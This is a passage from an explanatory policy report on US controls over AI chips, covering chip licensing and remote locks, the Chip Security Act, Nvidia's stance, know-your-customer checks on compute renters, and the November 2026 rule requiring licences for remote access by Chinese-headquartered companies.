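Shorter licences give tighter control, but they make a broken connection riskier for honest users. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers as a backup. Each licence request would send out about 10 kilobytes, and operators of air-gapped data centres might not allow even that.

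### Farm machinery from Ukraine

Remote locks already work on farm machinery. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian soldiers had taken nearly $5 million worth of it from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of the machinery went to Chechnya, more than 1,100 kilometres away, where people tried to use it and found it had been locked remotely. CNN's source in Melitopol said they seemed to be looking for a way around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

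The case shows that a seller can exclude a thief from using stolen goods, even in territory where no friendly police force could recover them. But those machines were built to communicate with the dealer while working in open fields. An AI chip can run in a closed building whose owner controls every connection, so Petrie's design relies on a licence rather than a remote shutdown command.

The dealer also didn't get its machines back, and a lock on an AI chip would have the same limitation. In the earlier example of 1,000 chips that a government regretted selling after six months, a lock would deny the buyer the remaining 4,500 chip-years, but it wouldn't free them for anyone else, as ending a rental would.

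### Who would control the licences

A licensed chip works only if both the party that has it and the party that renews its licence agree. Whoever renews the licences could also refuse an ordinary customer, for example to win a trade dispute. Petrie's paper leaves open who should decide, but suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence.

This helps against abuse by one government, but how much it helps depends on how many countries must approve a licence. Suppose five countries hold keys. If any three can approve a licence, three countries would have to refuse in order to stop someone's chips. If all five must approve, any one country could stop anyone's chips by refusing. Requiring more approvals therefore makes it harder to issue a licence improperly but easier to withhold one improperly.

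Accidents could be just as damaging. A flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate work, and if the authoriser lost every copy of its keys, the chips would never work again. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock them all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that attackers could learn to trigger the lock on chips that may run hospitals and critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries. This is a strong argument against a licensing system but a much weaker one against location checks, because an attacker who broke into a well-isolated location system couldn't turn chips off. The attacker might learn where the chips are, which would be serious for a military site.

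The Center's historical comparison is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. The Center says that an AT&T researcher found a flaw in 1994 that allowed unauthorised access. In fact the researcher, Matt Blaze, found that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Clipper is therefore better evidence that mandatory controls can fail than that they will let intruders in. The CAIS Action Fund replies that location software wouldn't read anybody's data or need new hardware. The distinction is fair, but it wouldn't apply to Petrie's blocks, which are new hardware meant to stop the chip.

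Foreign customers may also lose trust in American chips. Transformer suggests that a mandate could push them towards suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips are still well behind. Supporters reply that tracking would let the United States sell more chips to friendly countries, because it could check that the chips stayed there. Petrie made a similar case for licensing in 2024, suggesting that manufacturers could sell locked chips to customers they otherwise couldn't supply. The argument is more persuasive for tracking than for licensing. The Malaysian government might accept that Washington can find out which country a chip is in, but it has much more to lose if Washington can shut down its data centres.

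### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By July, it was due to go into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Faisal reports that Senator Scott's approval on 3 December was the last needed, and that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Act will therefore probably become law, although Congress had not released the final text when Scott approved it.

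The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the Act's March version, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department would choose among them. This answers the objection that air-gapped data centres couldn't comply, but it also means the law might not lead to any location checks by the chips themselves. Rehman also thinks periodic inspections are too weak, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare.

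The deadlines are also longer. Commerce would have a year to require the basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger, "enhanced" mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, enhanced mechanisms might not be mandatory until the end of 2030. They might never be required, because the March version says Commerce "may" require them, where the original said "shall".

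The main dispute is whether the bill leads to a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund says that it "explicitly forbids" one, but the clause the Fund quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still build one, and a different law could require one.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy goes too far in the other direction when it says that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch. Its evidence is section 4(b) of the Senate bill, which tells the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* is more accurate when it says that the draft avoids a mandatory kill switch and leaves measures such as slowing chips for a later study. A study can still lead to a mandate,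 so critics are right to watch whether the clause on kill switches also limits the enhanced mechanisms in the final text.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's public slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company objects to hardware functions that someone other than the owner controls, but not to all monitoring. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software features under the user's control "are not hardware backdoors", and that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop".

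In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

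This is Foster's account of a conversation. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm it. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds abroad to use software that estimates location partly from network delays. That makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible. The association has a better case about scale, since Nvidia's tool covers so few of the world's chips, and about holders who try to deceive the system.

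Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go further than tracking. In 2025, Reuters reported that he planned a bill that would also prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The Act does not require this, and Foster now intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027. Advanced GPUs would then need a licence to operate, which would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Critics who expect tracking to lead to remote control can cite his plans. But his plan to write a separate bill suggests that he doesn't expect the Act to give the government that power.

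## Identifying renters and licensing remote access

A location check can show that a chip is still in Kuala Lumpur, but the person sending it instructions may be in Shenzhen. To exclude that person, the cloud provider has to know who they are. If it can't tell a Malaysian start-up from a Chinese company's subsidiary, it must refuse both or serve both, and most providers would rather serve both.

Banks have the same problem with account holders, so governments require them to carry out *know-your-customer* (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns that customer. Until November 2026, US export rules put no general KYC duty on companies that rent out chips.

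### What a provider can see

A provider learns a good deal about its customers just by billing them and keeping its machines running.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Which account pays the bill | Who gave the payer the money |
| Ownership papers | Registered owners and directors | An owner who acts through somebody else |
| Chip-hours | The size of the customer's project | Its purpose |
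| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and when | What they are working on |
| Network traffic | How much data goes in and out, and to which addresses | The contents, and who is behind an address |

Chip-hours are the most reliable of these, because the provider measures them itself. Power draw is a useful check when the customer leases whole servers and runs its own software on them, because it doesn't depend on what the customer says they are doing. A thousand busy H100s draw about 1.2 megawatts.

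Network traffic can help distinguish training from answering questions. In the earlier training example, the customer uploads 40 terabytes of text, and then little needs to cross the outside network until the customer downloads the weights. A chatbot exchanges a few kilobytes at a time with thousands of people and gets busier when they are awake. A provider can often notice this difference without reading the data, but it won't learn what the model is for.

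Providers usually can't see a customer's data and code. Contracts often forbid them to look, as Microsoft's privacy commitments did in the Israeli case. Customers also encrypt their files, and an H100 can run in a mode that hides the data it is processing even from the machine's operator.

A reseller's customers are usually invisible too, since the provider's records name only the reseller.

The provider may also be several companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised in its guidance on data centres that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, control access to them and use the compute. The landlord, who knows how much electricity the chips use, may never learn a customer's name. The company that controls the logins knows the names on the accounts but may not have the ownership papers. None of these companies can check a customer properly unless they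 share what they know.

### Know-your-customer proposals and current practice

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their customers much as banks do. The requirement would cover only customers above a threshold, which the government would adjust as AI developed, so providers would not have to investigate customers with small projects, such as students. Providers would keep records of large customers and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to build its own expertise and persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes.

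In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed a broader role for providers, who would secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers say about their activities, and enforce rules by restricting access. Record-keeping is the easiest of these tasks because providers already need most of the records for billing. Verification is much harder because providers have to check claims about work they normally can't read.

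In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those who trained large models. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended.

Checks still vary between providers. A company that leases thousands of chips negotiates a contract, and the provider has good commercial reasons to find out whether the customer can pay. But a credit check has a different purpose from an export check. A rich parent company in China makes a customer more likely to pay, so a provider concerned only about being paid might welcome one.

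The best measurements of how such checks fail come from related businesses. Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which shows that people can get past the checks on a service with many users. But those accounts bought a model's answers rather than computing time, and a provider can look much more closely at a customer who wants to rent thousands of chips.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested checks on company ownership in *Global Shell Games* (2014) by posing as customers who wanted anonymous companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none. Many countries have since tightened their rules, so the failure rate may be lower now.

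This matters for chip rental because a provider relies partly on company papers that somebody else has prepared. It also shows why Egan and Heim wanted other countries to join, since strict checks at one provider achieve little if a customer can get the same chips from a lax one. If 48% of firms fail to ask properly, a customer who approaches three at random has a $1 - 0.52^3 \approx 86\%$ chance of finding at least one such firm.

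### How US law treated renting

For most of the history of cloud computing, US export law did not treat renting out a computer as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also did not consider it an export when a foreign user ran software on an American server but couldn't download it.

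This was a reasonable reading of rules about goods and technology crossing borders, and it probably did little harm while the computers were ordinary. It became awkward once the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022.

BIS began to limit the exception by attaching conditions to the chips. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 listed 18 favoured places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. According to JD Supra, the rule required some buyers to promise not to transfer chips outside these places, "including through the provision of Infrastructure-as-a-Service". For shipments above 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive the promise before the first chip left. In May 2025, BIS warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence.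 The January 2026 rule on H200s required applicants to list certain remote users.

In Congress, Representative Michael Lawler took a more direct approach in 2025 by introducing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access itself. He argued that existing controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026. That June, Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which is aimed at cloud providers. Its sponsors were also worried about Chinese customers using data centres inside the United States.

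The Commerce Department issued its own rule before either bill had become law.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered AI chips if three things are true:

1. The party making the transaction knows the chips will be used in a data centre that gives customers remote access.
2. That access amounts to more than 12,000,000 TPP.
3. It goes to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country in Group D:5.

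Group D:5 is the US list of more than 20 countries under arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule applies when the customer or its parent has its headquarters in one of these countries, and the data centre can be anywhere abroad. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese under the rule, even if all its staff work in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly describes the rule as covering data centres in the listed countries.

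In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. The government can also infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out, so a provider can't protect itself by not asking questions.

The TPP of an H100 is 15,824, so the threshold comes to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}.$$

The 759th needs a licence. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers.

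| Chip | TPP of each | Most chips without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |

The big overseas leases are far above this. Tencent's 100,000 GPUs would have been over 130 times the threshold even if each had been only as fast as an H100.

But at the speeds assumed earlier, 758 H100s could still run about 6,000 AI agents around the clock with the one-terabyte model, or serve about 2.6 million people. A GPT-4-scale training run would take them more than three years. So the threshold is a reasonable way to keep Chinese developers from training leading models quickly, but it wouldn't stop a small group from using a dangerous model that already exists.

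TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 759 H100s for one day crosses it after using about two chip-years of compute. A customer that rents 700 for five years stays below it and uses 3,500 chip-years, more than the GPT-4-scale run takes. Adding a limit on chip-hours would catch the second customer, and it would be easy to apply because providers already count chip-hours for billing.

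It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to several combined. The Department of Commerce refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the total a data centre provides to Chinese and other covered companies. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, none is near the threshold, but together they exceed it. Providers need to know which reading is correct before they can set quotas.

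### Linked sites, later changes and existing customers

The threshold also applies across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster explains that these are facilities networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider gives one Chinese customer access to 300 H100s at each of three sites in Johor, the total of 900 is over the threshold if the sites are linked, but no site reaches it alone. Most large cloud companies connect their data centres, so how the government interprets "unified whole" could matter as much as the size of the threshold.

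A provider may need a licence long after it buys its chips. Suppose a Malaysian company installs 2,000 H100s for a local bank and, two years later, offers a Chinese developer remote access to 1,000 of them. The rule requires a licence at that point, even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original export.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, the Commerce Department threatens their future supply of chips. The department may have had little choice but to rely on this threat, because a provider that continues an old rental isn't importing a chip or changing its use. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, and providers can point out that BIS's opinions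 had treated renting as outside its rules.

BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so it could let a Chinese carmaker rent 1,000 chips and refuse a supplier to the Chinese army. This policy is more lenient than the one for sales to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, where BIS presumes denial.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses what an online shop or social media company shows its users. These systems are a large and mostly harmless use of chips, but the same chips could train a language model, and a provider normally can't read its customer's code to check. It has to accept the customer's word, negotiate a right to inspect the work, or infer the use from power consumption and network traffic. The exemption may be the hardest part of the rule to apply to companies such as ByteDance, which build both recommender systems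 and language models.

### How the rule reaches compute through the chip

The rule is an *end-use control*, an export rule triggered by an item's intended use and not only by its destination. It does not classify renting out compute as an export.

In the example of the Malaysian bank, the 1,000 chips never leave the building. But US export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", and the rule requires a licence for some of these transfers. The government can therefore regulate the rental as a transfer of the chips, without claiming authority over computing services in general. According to Wiley's note, the rule narrows BIS's old exception for computing services but doesn't fully overturn it.

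This works only if the chip stays under US control after the sale. Export law often exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster points out that the new control has no such minimum, so the chips remain controlled even inside a server built abroad. BIS has also kept the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips made in Taiwan.

The rule appears not to cover rentals of chips inside the United States, though another restriction might. Its declared target is computing power in foreign data centres. If an American company buys 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese developer, no chip is exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Carnegie Endowment warned about this gap. A law that covered remote access directly, as Lawler proposed, could also apply to those chips.

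### An honest provider

The rule works best when the provider wants to obey it. Suppose a Malaysian provider has 5,000 H100s and a customer asks for 2,000. The customer's company papers show a parent company in Hangzhou. The 2,000 H100s total about 31.6 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold. The provider can apply for a licence, offer the customer fewer chips or refuse, and it can enforce whatever limit it chooses with its ordinary management software.

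A cloud provider has to keep checking who owns a customer throughout the contract. If a Chinese company buys a Singaporean customer halfway through, the provider may then need a licence because the customer has a Chinese parent, even though nothing has changed in the data centre.

An honest Malaysian provider also needs a licence to get new chips for its other customers. The rule adds a separate requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

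| Provider | Licence to receive new chips for ordinary customers? | Licence to use them for Chinese companies above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| French company in France | No | Yes |

The rule therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in Southeast Asia. It may also improve enforcement, since Washington can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But a Malaysian provider that checks its customers carefully has good reason to find the rule unfair.

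### A chain of resellers

When chips are rented through a reseller, an honest provider may not deal with the final customer. Suppose the Malaysian provider rents 3,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 2,000 of them to a company in Dubai with a Chinese parent. The provider's contract, invoices and ownership papers all concern the reseller.

The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so it still applies when a customer rents through a reseller. But it is hard to prove what the provider knew. The provider has a good defence if it asked for a list of users and the reseller lied, but not if it saw payments that made no sense and asked no questions. The party most clearly at fault may be a reseller that owns no chips and has few other assets to seize.

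ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China must identify their end users. To comply, providers will need resellers to name their customers and allow audits. Resellers have a commercial reason to object, because a provider that knows who their customers are could undercut them by selling directly.

If investigators uncover the chain, the provider can cut off the customer remotely and rent the 2,000 chips to somebody else. Chips smuggled to Shenzhen would already be out of reach. Checks on renters can therefore be useful even if they are imperfect, as long as someone discovers the failure before the customer finishes its work.

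### A customer with several providers

Suppose a Chinese company openly rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers. Each provider knows who the customer is and stays below the threshold of 758 H100s. Together they supply 2,800 H100s, or about 44 million TPP, nearly four times the threshold.

Better identity checks wouldn't help here, because none of the providers knows the total. Somebody would have to collect records from all four. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000 to one agency, and splitting deposits to avoid those reports is a crime. A comparable system for compute would need providers, including those outside the United States, to report rentals well below the licensing threshold.

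The split matters less if the customer wants to train one large model. Slow connections between the four sites would delay the training, and connecting them closely enough to work as one might make them count as "linked data centres". But a customer that wants to use a model to answer the public's questions loses very little, because each site can run its own copy.

US export rules already forbid acting with intent to evade them, so a customer that split its order among providers to evade the rules could be breaking the law even if none of the providers was. Proving intent would be difficult, though, because companies have legitimate reasons to use several clouds, such as price and protection against outages.

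### Objections and replies

The Commerce Department put the rule into effect before asking for comments. Johnson reports that the department relied on powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing providers must have licences, so these providers have to prepare for a threshold and a definition of linked data centres that could still change.

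Issuing the rule quickly prevented some of the rush that advance notice would have caused, because months of consultation would have given Chinese companies longer to reserve overseas capacity and finish training runs. This is a good argument for acting at once on new rentals, but a weaker one for giving providers only 90 days to deal with existing ones.

In August, Wang (2026) wrote in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that restrictions on remote use could increase the compliance burden on cloud providers and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. The threshold limits that burden, because renting 758 H100s costs about $13 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and a provider can afford to check a customer who pays that much. Resellers are harder to check, since each may have hundreds of small customers and the provider needs to know whether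 any of them share a Chinese parent company.

Nvidia had already put its own pressure on providers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia required foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and quotes the reaction that "It will definitely hurt business". This condition limits how much a provider depends on China, while the government's licence requirement limits how much compute Chinese companies get. If revenue matched chip use, a provider with 100,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition while renting 49,000 to Chinese customers, about 65 times the number that triggers the licence requirement.

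Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule doesn't present the evidence for extra licensing in each country. For Malaysia, there is at least some public evidence, including a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures for the server trade. The objection is more persuasive for Brazil, which has hardly appeared in the known smuggling and rental cases.

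Supporters mainly reply that it made little sense to stop a Chinese developer from buying 10,000 H100s but let it rent them for five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. People who prefer renting to selling can also support the rule, because it keeps renting possible and lets the government decide when to refuse.

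### Doubts about enforcement

The Megaspeed investigation is one example of how long enforcement can take. According to a government statement reported by ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police carried out on-site checks. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. An investigation of this length would probably end long after a customer had finished a three-month training run.

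Finding evidence was only part of the reason for the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government that knows who a customer is and has the power to exclude it can still decide to wait for diplomatic reasons.

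Responsibility for the new rule is also unusually divided. BIS has to administer it and explain to providers what "significant" compute and linked data centres mean, but announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This doesn't make the rule invalid.

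Foreign governments could help, since they can inspect data centres on their territory. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, with possible consequences including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. These threats give Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate. They may also make a government less eager to publicise violations that Washington could use against it.

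Bureaucracy Times asks how the government will measure success. Comparing the compute that Chinese companies use abroad with the amount BIS has licensed would be a better measure than counting licences, which misses customers who never appear in an application. Outside estimates of overseas use currently vary so widely that they would reveal only a very large change, so BIS would need reports from the providers.

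### The defence bill

Congress could still add to these controls through its annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version the full House had passed by mid-October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Negotiators had to reconcile the two, and by 5 December 2026 they had not released an agreed text, so it was still uncertain whether the bill would require licences for remote access.

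| Measure | What it would mainly control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of Blackwell-class chips to China | In the Senate's version, with Scott's support |
| Chip Security Act | Checks on where exported chips are | Expected in the final bill |
| Bill on chipmaking equipment | Sales of machines that make advanced chips | Part of the proposed package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Use of chips over a network | Passed by the House as a separate bill, with no final text settling its place in the package |
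| Cloud Security Act | Cloud providers that serve Chinese companies | Introduced in June, with no final text settling its place in the package |

The first three would not affect most renting, since neither a ban on sales to China nor a location check stops a Chinese company from renting chips located in Thailand. The equipment bill would make it harder for China to build its own chips, which could increase demand for rented ones.

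Some critics wanted Congress to leave chip policy out of the annual defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called for a "clean" bill that would avoid harming the AI chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Adding chip measures to the bill also reduces the time for debating each one. But the Remote Access Security Act had already passed the House on its own, so the objection about debate time applies less to it than to the newer proposals.

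If Congress included Lawler's bill, BIS would have clearer authority over remote access and could extend licensing to chips that never leave the United States. The November rule would also be easier to defend in court. But an administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could still approve licence applications, raise the threshold or decline to investigate.
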